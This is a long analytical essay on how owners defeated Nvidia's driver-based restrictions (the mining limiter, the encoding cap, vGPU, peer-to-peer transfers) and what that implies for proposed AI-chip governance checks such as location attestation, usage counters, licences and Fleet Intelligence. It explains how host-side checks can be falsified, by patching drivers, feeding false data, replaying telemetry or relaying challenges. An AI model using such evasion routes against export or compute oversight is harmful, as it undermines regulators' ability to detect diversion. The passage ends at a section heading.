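Ethereum should have been one of the easier workloads to recognise. Another reader of the same article argued that it had a distinctive pattern of memory use, and that changing the algorithm would have split the currency in two. The miners had to keep producing valid Ethereum hashes, so they had less freedom than someone trying to disguise an arbitrary program, but they still got back to full speed in less than a year.

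The limiter was also weak because Nvidia needed to be able to turn it off. Nvidia's engineers evidently used drivers without the full limiter for internal work, and the cards accepted at least one of these drivers outside the company. A firmware setting for SR-IOV might have the same weakness if Nvidia ever released the wrong firmware, but a fuse would not.

Signed firmware had a limited role in both cases. No modified driver is known to have defeated the first limiter, so the signature checks may have worked as Nvidia intended, but they couldn't stop a genuine Nvidia driver from switching the limiter off. With SR-IOV, signatures may have prevented owners from changing the relevant firmware, or fuses may have made the signatures irrelevant.

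The outcomes could also differ for reasons unrelated to where Nvidia put the restriction. Full-speed mining was worth about $5 a day on a single cheap card, and companies such as NiceHash had a commercial reason to spend months on the problem. vGPU on GeForce cards mostly attracted hobbyists, so probably nobody has put as much effort into removing the Ampere restriction. Nvidia also made many other changes to its chips and vGPU software between Turing and Ampere, and any of them might have contributed to the crash on the RTX 3090. And people who wanted to share a consumer card among virtual machines could easily buy a used Turing card and unlock that instead.

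## How much work is a driver patch, and who uses it?

Somebody only has to work out how to remove a driver restriction once. But a binary patch usually fits only one driver version, so each new release creates more work. For about ten years, volunteers have been updating the patch that removes the encoding cap.

A copy of keylase's documentation from about November 2023, *NVENC and NvFBC patches for Nvidia drivers*, lists 167 Linux drivers. The project had an encoding patch for 166 of them and a screen-capture patch for 129. The list had nearly 70 drivers in 2020, so contributors added about one every two weeks after that. The list is weaker evidence of how many drivers they missed, because it might omit drivers that nobody worked on.

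In Ecosyste.ms' snapshot from early 2025, the routine is that a user asks for support for a new driver and a contributor submits a small change that adds it. One person was submitting nearly all the Linux changes and another most of the Windows ones. For two Linux drivers, 550.127.08 and 550.142, the patch came about six and eight days after the request. A request for a third, 570.86.15, was still open after ten days. When detian's Arch Linux package failed on a new driver in May 2025, users waited at least three days for a working version. These delays are counted from the request or complaint, so the time since Nvidia released the driver was probably longer.

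The bigger risk to the patch has been a shortage of volunteers. In *Deletion Request for nvidia-utils-keylase*, tytan652 (2021) asked Arch Linux to remove another package based on the patch because keylase's project no longer had a maintainer. tytan652 offered a replacement using the "future-proof" patcher, which searches for the check automatically. Somebody then took over keylase's project, which went on to support more than 40 newer drivers. In early 2025 its main Linux contributor posted a request titled "New maintainer needed". On TechPowerUp's forum, abbaccadd0 complained that the project was "slow to update" and suggested using the copy kept by its main Windows contributor.

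The patch has therefore depended on one or two people at a time, but others can replace them because their work is public and a successor only has to repeat a known change.

### From a script to a checkbox

Most people who use the patch don't need to know how it works. On Windows, many can get it through TechPowerUp's NVCleanstall tool, where they only have to select an option while installing the driver. A user suggested the option in *[Feature request] add checkbox to automatically install Nvenc patch*, and TechPowerUp added it in version 1.15, around the beginning of 2023.

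The option still needs the same upkeep. Several people reported that the first version crashed. In June 2023 a user reported in *NVEnc patch not working whilst installing* (C0D3 M4513R) that the tool automatically chose the patch for driver 535.98 and then failed. According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC*, a change in Nvidia's drivers broke the option and version 1.16 fixed it. Version 1.17 removed the "experimental" label.

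Keylase's project has also made the patch easier to use on Linux. It can patch copies of the driver bundled with some applications, as well as drivers inside containers, which keep a program and its files separate from the rest of the computer. Other projects also direct users to the patch. In March 2023, nyanmisaka posted a link to it on FFmpeg's bug tracker, below a report about the encoding cap.

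Many of these users run media servers at home. Keylase's documentation links to guides for Plex and Unraid, two popular products for this, and to a list of how many streams different patched cards can convert for Plex. Nobody knows how many people use the patch, and some of them may hardly need it. Sammy (2021), who ran an Emby media server, put off a driver update in July 2021 because Sammy was unsure whether the patch supported it. A few days after updating, Sammy had noticed no problems but didn't know whether the server had converted more than two videos at once since the update.

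### What do users give up?

A patched driver can be less reliable. Some users of the encoding patch found that the encoder sometimes crashed, which also crashed OBS, the streaming program. Ecosyste.ms lists a report of a kernel panic, a crash of the whole operating system, after someone ran 16 encodes in two hours. Another user could open only nine sessions on an RTX 3060 with the patch for driver 565.77. These reports don't establish that the patch was at fault. Sixteen encodes could overload a card or expose a bug that Nvidia never noticed because its cap kept GeForce owners from triggering it.

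Users may also have to choose between the patch and a security update. GamingOnLinux (2025) advised readers in August 2025 to keep their drivers fairly up to date because Nvidia had recently disclosed more security flaws. The newest Linux driver that keylase's project is known to support dates from three months earlier. Anyone who relied on the patch might have had to stay on a driver with known flaws, give up the extra sessions or find another tool. Someone running a home media server might accept the risk, but a company that receives video files from strangers would have more reason to worry.

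Under Nvidia's driver licence, the company has no duty to support the software unless a separate agreement requires it. Losing support therefore matters less to GeForce owners than to businesses that pay for such an agreement, as vGPU customers do.

### What does code signing protect?

Windows applies its strictest signature checks to software that runs in its core, such as the driver's kernel module. It normally won't load a module without a trusted signature, even for a user with full administrator rights. This helps keep malware out of the core and catches drivers that someone has tampered with between Nvidia and the customer. Windows will usually load a user-space library without a valid signature, leaving any check to the application.

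An administrator can relax the rule for kernel modules too. *nvidia-patcher* (dartraiden, 2022) makes Nvidia's mining cards usable for games and can also add keylase's encoding patch. It signs the altered driver with a certificate created on the owner's computer. Windows loads a driver signed this way only in test mode, a setting for developers trying out their own drivers.

Many of the anti-cheat systems that multiplayer games use to detect modified games won't work in test mode. A computer's owner can relax the rules in Windows but can't make a game company accept a computer in that state. The owner could try to hide test mode from the game, much as passthrough users hid their hypervisors from Nvidia's driver, but anti-cheat developers look for this kind of trick.

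Test mode is unnecessary if someone signs the driver with a certificate that Windows already trusts. dartraiden says that such certificates sometimes leak from companies but that supplying them would be illegal, and warns users not to ask for one.

Linux gives the owner more freedom, since people routinely compile their own kernel modules. Some computers use Secure Boot, which checks signatures from startup, and may reject an unsigned module. The owner can usually add a personal key to the computer's list of accepted keys and sign the module with it.

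On either system, then, code signing can't keep an administrator from running a modified driver unless somebody else controls the list of trusted keys.

### Direct transfers between graphics cards

The driver patch most relevant to AI work enables peer-to-peer transfers (P2P), in which one GPU reads or writes another's memory directly. People often divide an AI model among several GPUs, which must then exchange data constantly. Without P2P, that data passes through the computer's main memory.

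Nvidia doesn't support P2P on its recent GeForce cards. Early drivers for the RTX 4090 reported that it was available, but programs that tried to use it could hang or produce wrong results. Nvidia's engineers said that P2P was "not supported on 4090" and that future drivers would report this correctly, according to a post quoted in *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*. In *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, one owner asked whether anyone who wanted to train models on several cards now had to buy Quadros. Liu, a news editor at Tom's Hardware, recommended professional cards to anyone who needed P2P and noted that the older RTX A6000 was still available for $4,650.

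Tiny Corp, a startup led by George Hotz, had a commercial reason to find another solution. It develops tinygrad, a free program for running AI models, and was designing an AI computer called the TinyBox. The original design used six AMD gaming cards, but TechPowerUp reported that software problems led the company to adopt the RTX 4090. By mid-April 2024, Tiny Corp had published a version of Nvidia's open kernel module that enabled P2P on that card.

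The card can make its memory visible to other devices through a range of addresses, and Nvidia's module already contained code for using this range for P2P. Tiny Corp changed the module to use that code on GeForce cards too. Because Nvidia publishes the module's source, the developers could read and edit it instead of searching through compiled instructions.

The change works on other GeForce models. In *Low performance when running over NVLink*, sheepymeh (2024) found that it made transfers between some pairs of cards about three times as fast on a computer with seven RTX 3090s. But two of the cards were also connected by NVLink, a dedicated high-speed link, and transfers between them fell from about 100 gigabytes per second to 17. Hotz replied that he had tested only 4090s, which don't have NVLink, and that Tiny Corp was maintaining the module just for the TinyBox.

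Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, have since used P2P to train a language model with about 2 billion parameters from scratch. They trained it on RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University in Beijing, using 24 cards at first and later 96. They estimated that the computing cost $6,900 and that an RTX 5090 gave about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as the H200, a data-centre GPU. They wrote that "policy and cost constraints" had put Nvidia's newest data-centre chips out of their reach.

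Each of their servers held eight cards, and a modified kernel module enabled P2P among the cards. To connect the servers, they also wanted each card to exchange data directly with the network hardware, which Nvidia doesn't support on GeForce cards either. They found that a very small binary patch to the user-space CUDA library was enough to enable this.

The table gives the results of both tests. "Combining results" means that all the cards add up their results and each receives the total, which they must do repeatedly during training.

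| What the test measured | Cards | Without the change | With the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way transfer between two cards | RTX 3090 | 15.8 GB/s | 50.2 GB/s | sheepymeh |
| One-way transfer between two cards | RTX 5090 | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s | Luo and colleagues |
| Two-way transfer between two cards | RTX 5090 | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s | Luo and colleagues |
| Delay before data arrives | RTX 5090 | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds | Luo and colleagues |
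| Combining results from 4 cards on one processor | RTX 5090 | 16.3 GB/s | 46.3 GB/s | Luo and colleagues |
| Combining results from 8 cards in one server | RTX 5090 | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s | Luo and colleagues |
| Combining results from 24 cards in three servers | RTX 5090 | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s | Luo and colleagues |

The last row shows the effect of the CUDA patch, and the others show the effect of P2P. Luo and colleagues noted that their training method also works with Nvidia's normal driver, but with slower communication. They left in place another restriction that halves the speed of some of the RTX 5090's AI calculations.

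A whole job speeds up much less than its transfers do, because the cards spend most of their time calculating. If a job spends 10 per cent of its time on transfers and P2P makes them twice as fast, the job still takes 95 per cent as long as before.

The results for running finished models vary. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (McLeod, 2026) reports a gain of 10 to 30 per cent on two RTX 3090s, but McLeod had tuned another part of the software at the same time. The figures are also inconsistent. McLeod's summary of the post gives 15 to 50 per cent, while the speeds listed in the post imply that the model ran more than twice as fast.

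*Dual RTX 5090 TP=2* reports a more informative test because it changed only whether the cards used P2P. P2P made transfers between the two cards about seven times as fast, but the average gain over nine workloads was just 2.7 per cent. Results ranged from a loss of 1.9 per cent to a gain of 4.7 per cent, and each workload was run only once, so some of the difference may be chance. In an earlier test on the same computer, with repeated runs of a different workload, P2P made the model 5 to 7 per cent slower. The patch may therefore not be worth the trouble for someone with two cards. A group that trains models on dozens of cards has more to gain because it moves much more data between them.

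P2P also weakens security. McLeod had to reduce a protection that limits which parts of memory each device can reach, and Luo and colleagues turned it off. McLeod advised people who run untrusted software to consider this before making the change.

Other volunteers have continued Tiny Corp's work. The module has to match the rest of the driver, so each release needs its own version. *Enabling NCCL P2P Communication for NVIDIA RTX 4090 Workstations* (2025) still used Tiny Corp's version for driver 565.57.01. By February 2026 McLeod was using the developer aikitoria's version for driver 590.48.01. The test on two RTX 5090s used a similar module for driver 610.43.03.

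Nvidia's position has not changed for the RTX 50 series. In *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, Nvidia replied that GeForce cards didn't support P2P and referred the user to its professional and data-centre ranges. But it has evidently not moved the restriction into the card, where it would be harder to remove.

### What do the licence and the law allow?

Under the 25 February 2025 version of Nvidia's driver licence, users may modify whatever Nvidia supplies as source code. They may not modify, decompile or reverse engineer the compiled parts, or bypass any "technical limitation" in the software. A user who breaks these terms automatically loses the licence and must delete the driver.

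The rule about technical limitations also appears in Debian's copy of the licence for an older driver, 550.54.15. NVIDIA's earlier GeForce licence has no such rule, but it forbids reverse engineering and almost all modification.

The encoding patch clearly breaks the current licence because it alters a compiled library to remove a limit. The P2P change is less clear, because modifying the open kernel module is allowed but the purpose is to remove a restriction. Nvidia also publishes that module under the MIT and GPL open-source licences, which permit modification, so the people who distribute altered versions are in a much stronger position than keylase. Luo and colleagues made a similar distinction when they named the modified module they had used but withheld the details of their CUDA patch because of Nvidia's licence.

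The licence also forbids using GeForce drivers in data centres, though the earlier version made an exception for blockchain processing, including cryptocurrency mining. The ban has probably affected businesses more than many of Nvidia's technical restrictions have. According to Luo and colleagues, it is why RTX 5090s are not widely available to rent from public providers, although some private ones offer them. A large rental company is easy for Nvidia to find and has a lot to lose in a dispute.

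Copyright law may restrict users even where the licence doesn't. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or distributing tools to do so. It has an exception for some reverse engineering that makes independently written programs work together.

It is uncertain whether the encoding cap is such a measure. The cap limits how much people can use a circuit they have bought, and they already have the driver. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a US appeals court overturned an injunction against a company whose chips got round a lock on printer cartridges. One reason was that anyone who had bought the printer could already read the program the lock supposedly protected. A GeForce owner could make a similar argument about the driver. The argument might be harder to make for vgpu_unlock,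 which decrypts data that Nvidia had encrypted.

The EU's Software Directive allows a lawful user to decompile a program when this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it, and a licence can't take that right away. But the exception doesn't clearly cover someone who only wants to remove a cap, and the directive normally requires the copyright owner's permission to alter a program.

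Changing the data that a program uses may be different. In *Sony v. Datel* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice considered software that changed the values a game console's programs kept in memory, but not the programs' code. It ruled that the directive didn't protect those values. The ruling might help someone who gives Nvidia's driver a false device ID, but not someone who distributes an altered library.

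Keylase's project has been public for about ten years, and the 2023 copy of its documentation mentions no legal complaint from Nvidia. Luo and colleagues could still cite aikitoria's module on GitHub in August 2026. Nvidia has evidently not forced either project offline for good, but it may have contacted developers or business users privately. Suing volunteers would bring Nvidia little money and might advertise the patches.

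### Could AI agents make patches cheaper?

An AI agent could probably do much of the work of maintaining a patch. It would have to find a known check in slightly different code, change it and test the result. The test is simple, since it only checks whether the card opens more sessions than the cap allows. An agent could also work on a driver as soon as Nvidia released it, so the patch would no longer depend on one or two volunteers having time.

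No AI agent is known to have found or updated one of these patches, so nobody has measured how much work an agent would save. One hobbyist used AI to write a Linux driver for a cheap display adapter, with features the existing driver lacked. That shows AI can help an amateur with driver programming, but writing new source code is a different task from analysing Nvidia's compiled code.

AI could save little effort on the encoding cap, because maintaining the patch already takes little work. It could make more difference to restrictions that nobody has yet worked out how to remove, where a person might have to read compiled code for weeks before knowing whether a patch was possible. It would not help with a function that Nvidia had disabled with a fuse.

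## Which checks on AI chips would depend on driver software?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were still bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A chip that reported its location would make smuggling easier to detect. Some researchers would also like chips to record how much computing they do, or to work only under a valid licence.

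*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses all three ideas. People were already discussing them in 2024, when two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, published reports on using functions built into chips to govern AI. Later work cites both reports.

Nearly all of these checks would involve the driver, because a GPU normally reaches the internet only through its host. In some designs, the host's software only carries messages that the card has signed. The owner can then delay or block a message, but can't alter it without the recipient noticing. In other designs, the host's software also produces the information or makes the decision, so the owner can change the result.

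### Measuring distance by response time

The simplest way to locate a chip remotely is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server records how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds.

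The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 km, because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. Someone hiding a smuggled chip could deliberately add a delay, but this would only make the chip seem further from where it was supposed to be. A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a busy network can also cause a slow one.

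Servers in several places can narrow the area further. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Even small unexplained delays matter, because light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, and the user might be a Chinese company renting it over the internet.

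*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software-based timing as feasible in the near term, but says hardware versions with strong tamper protection need more research.

The server times the reply and decides whether the result is acceptable, and the chip's owner controls neither step. The host's network software and driver carry the challenge to the card and the reply back. The design's weak point is whatever produces the reply. If a program on the host produces it, the server has measured only the distance to that program, and the owner could run a copy in Singapore while the card was in Hainan.

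### Why the key must stay in the chip

Attestation addresses this problem with a signed report from hardware that lets a remote party check what software or firmware a device is running. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and certifies the matching public key. When the chip starts, it calculates a digest of its firmware, a short number that would almost certainly change if the firmware did. When it receives a challenge, the chip signs the digest and the challenge together.

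The remote server verifies the signature with the public key to confirm which chip produced the report. It also checks that the report contains the challenge it just sent, so that the owner can't replay an old report. It then compares the digest with those of firmware the manufacturer has approved.

All of this fails if the host can read the private key. The owner could copy the key to another machine and sign whatever report the server expected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies this as the main security issue for location attestation, since a chip with a stolen key could be passed off as the original. A computer in Singapore with the key from the card in Hainan would pass the 10-millisecond test.

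If the key can't leave the card, the owner could still set up a computer in Singapore to relay the challenges, but forwarding each one to Hainan and waiting for the signed reply would take nearly 20 milliseconds. The check therefore needs both the signature, which shows which chip replied, and the timing test, which limits how far away that chip can be.

Unlike the key in Nvidia's vGPU check, this key never has to reach the driver, because the card uses it internally and gives the host only the signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already contains a protected environment that could support location attestation.

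However, attestation covers only what the device measures. A card can attest to its own firmware and settings, but it doesn't normally check the driver libraries or kernel module on the host. It could therefore produce a genuine report even if the driver has been altered.

The attestation report also has no effect until somebody acts on it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a mode called confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever operates the computer. In this mode the card can't run workloads until it is set to a "ready" state. According to Nvidia's documentation, this doesn't happen automatically when the card passes attestation, so the user or the software that manages the machines has to do it. This makes sense when the user is the one who needs to know whether the card is trustworthy. A regulator who distrusted the user would need the card or a remote server to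 decide whether workloads can run.

### Recording how much computing a chip does

A government might want to know about very large AI training runs, and the obvious way to measure their size is to count arithmetic operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the RAND report noted that the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and data sent over its links to other chips. Engineers use counters like these to make programs run faster.

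The chip counts in hardware, but today the driver passes the readings to a monitoring program on the host. Anyone who can alter the driver or the program can alter the reported numbers. A governance check would need signed firmware to read the counters inside the card and sign the total, so that the host only passed it on.

Even an accurate total from one chip would reveal little about the size of a training run. Suppose an agreement required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day, so reaching the threshold would take about 2,900 chips working for 100 days. No single chip's total would stand out, and a remote server would have to identify which chips had worked together and add up their totals.

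One proposed design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor next to the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor monitors all instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, so it could total the chip's work without counting any twice. It would take over measuring, deciding and signing from the host, and could also handle location checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an attempt to extract the second processor's key might cause the AI chip to destroy itself.

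No such system is in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" because there are no working prototypes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that these mechanisms would give the most direct view of what chips are doing, since other methods must infer it from outside. But it describes their security problems as severe and unsolved. In an agreement between the United States and China, for example, one side might not trust the companies that designed and made the chips.

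### Chips that need a licence

Offline licensing would go further than recording use, because a chip would stop or slow down when its licence ran out. "Offline" means the chip wouldn't need a constant connection to the licensing authority.

In a typical version, the authority signs a file that allows one chip to perform, say, 10²¹ operations. The owner copies the file to the host, and the driver delivers it to the card. The card's firmware verifies the signature and checks that the licence is for that chip. A counter in the chip then subtracts operations as the chip performs them. At the H100's speed in the earlier example, this licence would last about a month. The RAND report suggested a similar design, with extra circuits to compare the existing counters with limits set by a licence.

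Here too the host only relays messages, but blocking them soon disables the chip, because it needs new licences to keep working. An owner who blocks location reports, by contrast, can keep using the chip, at least until somebody follows up the missing report.

The driver could check the licence instead, which would be much easier to introduce. Nvidia already does this with vGPU. But the measurement and the decision would then both happen on a computer the owner controls.

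The table shows where each step would run.

| Check | Measurement | Authentication | Decision | Role of the host's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, with a reply from the card | Remote server times the reply | Signed firmware, using a key in silicon | Remote server | Carries the challenge and reply |
| Location, with a reply from the host | Remote server times the reply | Host | Remote server | Produces the reply |
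| Usage, through a monitoring program | Counters in silicon | Host | Remote server | Reads and sends the figures |
| Usage, with totals signed by the card | Counters in silicon | Signed firmware, using a key in silicon | Remote server | Carries the signed total |
| Licence, checked by the driver | Host | Host | Host | Runs the whole check |
| Licence, checked by the card | Counters in silicon | Signed firmware | Signed firmware | Delivers the licence |

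Nvidia opposes any function that would let someone disable its chips. In August 2025, after some policymakers and commentators suggested adding kill switches to exported chips, it replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) also quotes Nvidia as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia argued that these functions would give hackers a way into the chips and create other vulnerabilities.

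Part of this objection applies to offline licensing. A licence requirement needn't be secret, but the authority could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, and a fault in the licence check might stop thousands of chips at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a milder version in which the verifier could see the licensing but not veto it. The objection is much weaker against location reports, because a function that only reports can't turn a chip off. Nvidia has since developed a location-reporting function itself.

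### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced that it was developing monitoring software for data centres, an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would track power use, workload, memory bandwidth, errors, overheating and the health of the connections between GPUs. Reuters reported that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

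Nvidia distinguished this service from the functions it had objected to in August. It told CNBC, "There is no kill switch", according to a report republished by Vietnam Star. The trade publication Converge Digest described the service as read-only, meaning it can collect information from a GPU but can't change the GPU's settings or behaviour.

The service became generally available in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. It is free to customers with Nvidia data-centre GPUs from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, or the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Its main component is an agent, a small program that runs on the host and continuously sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the agent builds on existing monitoring tools, including Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager. These tools get their readings through the driver. Nvidia has published the agent's source code,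 so customers can check what it sends and compile an altered version.

Fleet Intelligence uses attestation for authentication. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares a GPU's signed measurements with the values Nvidia expects. The comparison can show that a GPU is genuine and running approved firmware. It doesn't necessarily authenticate the figures for power or workload, which pass through the driver and the agent after leaving the card.

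The service assesses location using information from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia does not appear to have said whether the GPU itself signs the replies that the service times. If the agent answers instead, the service is locating the agent rather than the GPU.

Older chips may have less protection. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports attestation in Fleet Intelligence only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Hopper GPUs can also use the service, but their reports would apparently depend on the host's software alone.

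Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for some cloud companies. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, as part of an expansion of its export-control compliance, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use the tool.

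*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then. Nvidia will also continue to check some customers' sites in person. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

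Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. It says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would legally require checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The original version called for "chip security mechanisms" on exported AI chips, which might include regular check-ins with a server and software-based authentication, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

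The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to an indictment the week before, which accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

The main American semiconductor industry association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that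 Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Supporters also argue that tracking could help exporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that BIS could approve more sales if it could detect diversion afterwards.

By July, the Senate was expected to add the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to include it in the final version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, which Politico called a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act had not become law as of 4 December 2026, but it is likely to, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

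The committee's text from March allows the check to be done in software. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The options include timed location checks, inspections, and attestations, meaning declarations by the company rather than signed reports from a chip. Rehman reads the text as requiring only one of these, chosen by the Commerce Department, so the department could rely on inspections and not use the driver at all. Rehman objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections, which might give an operator time to move evidence before the inspectors arrive.

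The text does require whatever mechanism the department chooses to enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could use this wording to reject a check that the host's owner could easily falsify, but the text doesn't specify how much tampering a mechanism must withstand.

The timetable favours software because Commerce would have one year from the Act's passage to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible when the Act passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that even a FlexHEG module for location checks, which would be quicker to introduce than a new AI chip, might need one to two years of development and another year for mass production and fitting to existing chips. The department would therefore have to start with inspections, declarations,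 or software and firmware for existing chips. Fleet Intelligence is an obvious candidate because Nvidia already offers it for location checks. Its agent runs on the owner's host.

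## How far do the Nvidia cases predict the fate of governance checks?

Fleet Intelligence's agent runs in the same place as Nvidia's encoding cap, on a computer that belongs to the customer. Customers removed the cap, so it seems reasonable to expect that some will defeat the agent too. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. The owner of an AI chip controls the host.
2. Whoever controls the host can alter a check that runs there, or give it false information.
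3. Some owners will have a reason to do this.
4. Therefore, the check will not bind those owners.

This applies only to checks in which the host's software does more than carry messages that the card has signed.

### Precedents in published work

Writers on AI chips have already used Nvidia's restrictions as evidence for opposite purposes. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites Tiny Corp's P2P driver to argue against export controls that rely on hardware limits. It describes P2P on the RTX 4090 as "soft locked" by Nvidia's driver. It also cites reports that Chinese groups were using RTX 3090s and 4090s for AI, and suggests that drivers like Tiny Corp's could make those groups' data centres more effective. The Tsinghua group's later work with RTX 5090s supports this.

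However, the patch is a small part of their case. Their main evidence is that the Chinese company Tencent used efficient software to train a leading model on H20s, slower chips that Nvidia could then legally sell in China. No export rule depended on the P2P restriction either, so nobody evaded a governance check by removing it.

Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which offers $2–10 million for work on governance functions in hardware, cites Nvidia's hash-rate limit on mining as an example of a rule that "standard hardware security features" already enforce, and suggests building similar systems for AI. It doesn't mention that miners had defeated the limiter. The limiter is a fair example of a vendor introducing a restriction quickly and getting some benefit from it, but it didn't hold against people with money at stake.

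Rohlf (2024) made a broader comparison with digital rights management, the technology that film and music companies use to limit copying. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had cited the iPhone, which stops owners from installing unauthorised apps, as evidence that such protection can work. Rohlf agreed that the iPhone's security processor had largely resisted attack, but argued that anyone trying to defeat an export check would invest far more than people who unlock phones.

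### Who controls the host?

In the Nvidia cases, the restriction was usually meant to stop the person who controlled the host. With AI chips, the person who controls the host and the person being restricted are often different. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider may control only a virtual machine on the provider's computer. If the provider honestly runs a usage check on the host, its customers can't switch the check off.

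A driver check could therefore restrict a tenant that a location check would miss, such as a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. The check would have to run outside the tenant's virtual machine, whereas Nvidia's passthrough block ran inside it. But some providers rent out whole computers, which can give the tenant nearly as much control as the owner.

Export controls have to work against owners too, since a smuggler who buys a server and ships it to China controls everything on it.

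### Can the owner always falsify the check?

In every case where Nvidia's check ran on the host, users got past it by altering the software, giving it false information or both, without having to break any cryptography. The restriction on Ampere cards has held, but it doesn't seem to depend on the host, so it isn't a counterexample. The mining limiter failed even though part of it was in the card.

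Software that monitors AI chips has the same weakness as the older checks, because an owner can falsify the readings it relies on. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a program that distinguishes AI training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy on nine types of Nvidia GPU. It uses readings from Nvidia's management library, such as power consumption, and the researchers also tested it against attempts to disguise training. But *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the host could report invented figures, or replay those from an authorised job while running a hidden one, much as vgpu_unlock did with the checks it bypassed.

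### Do owners have a reason to cheat?

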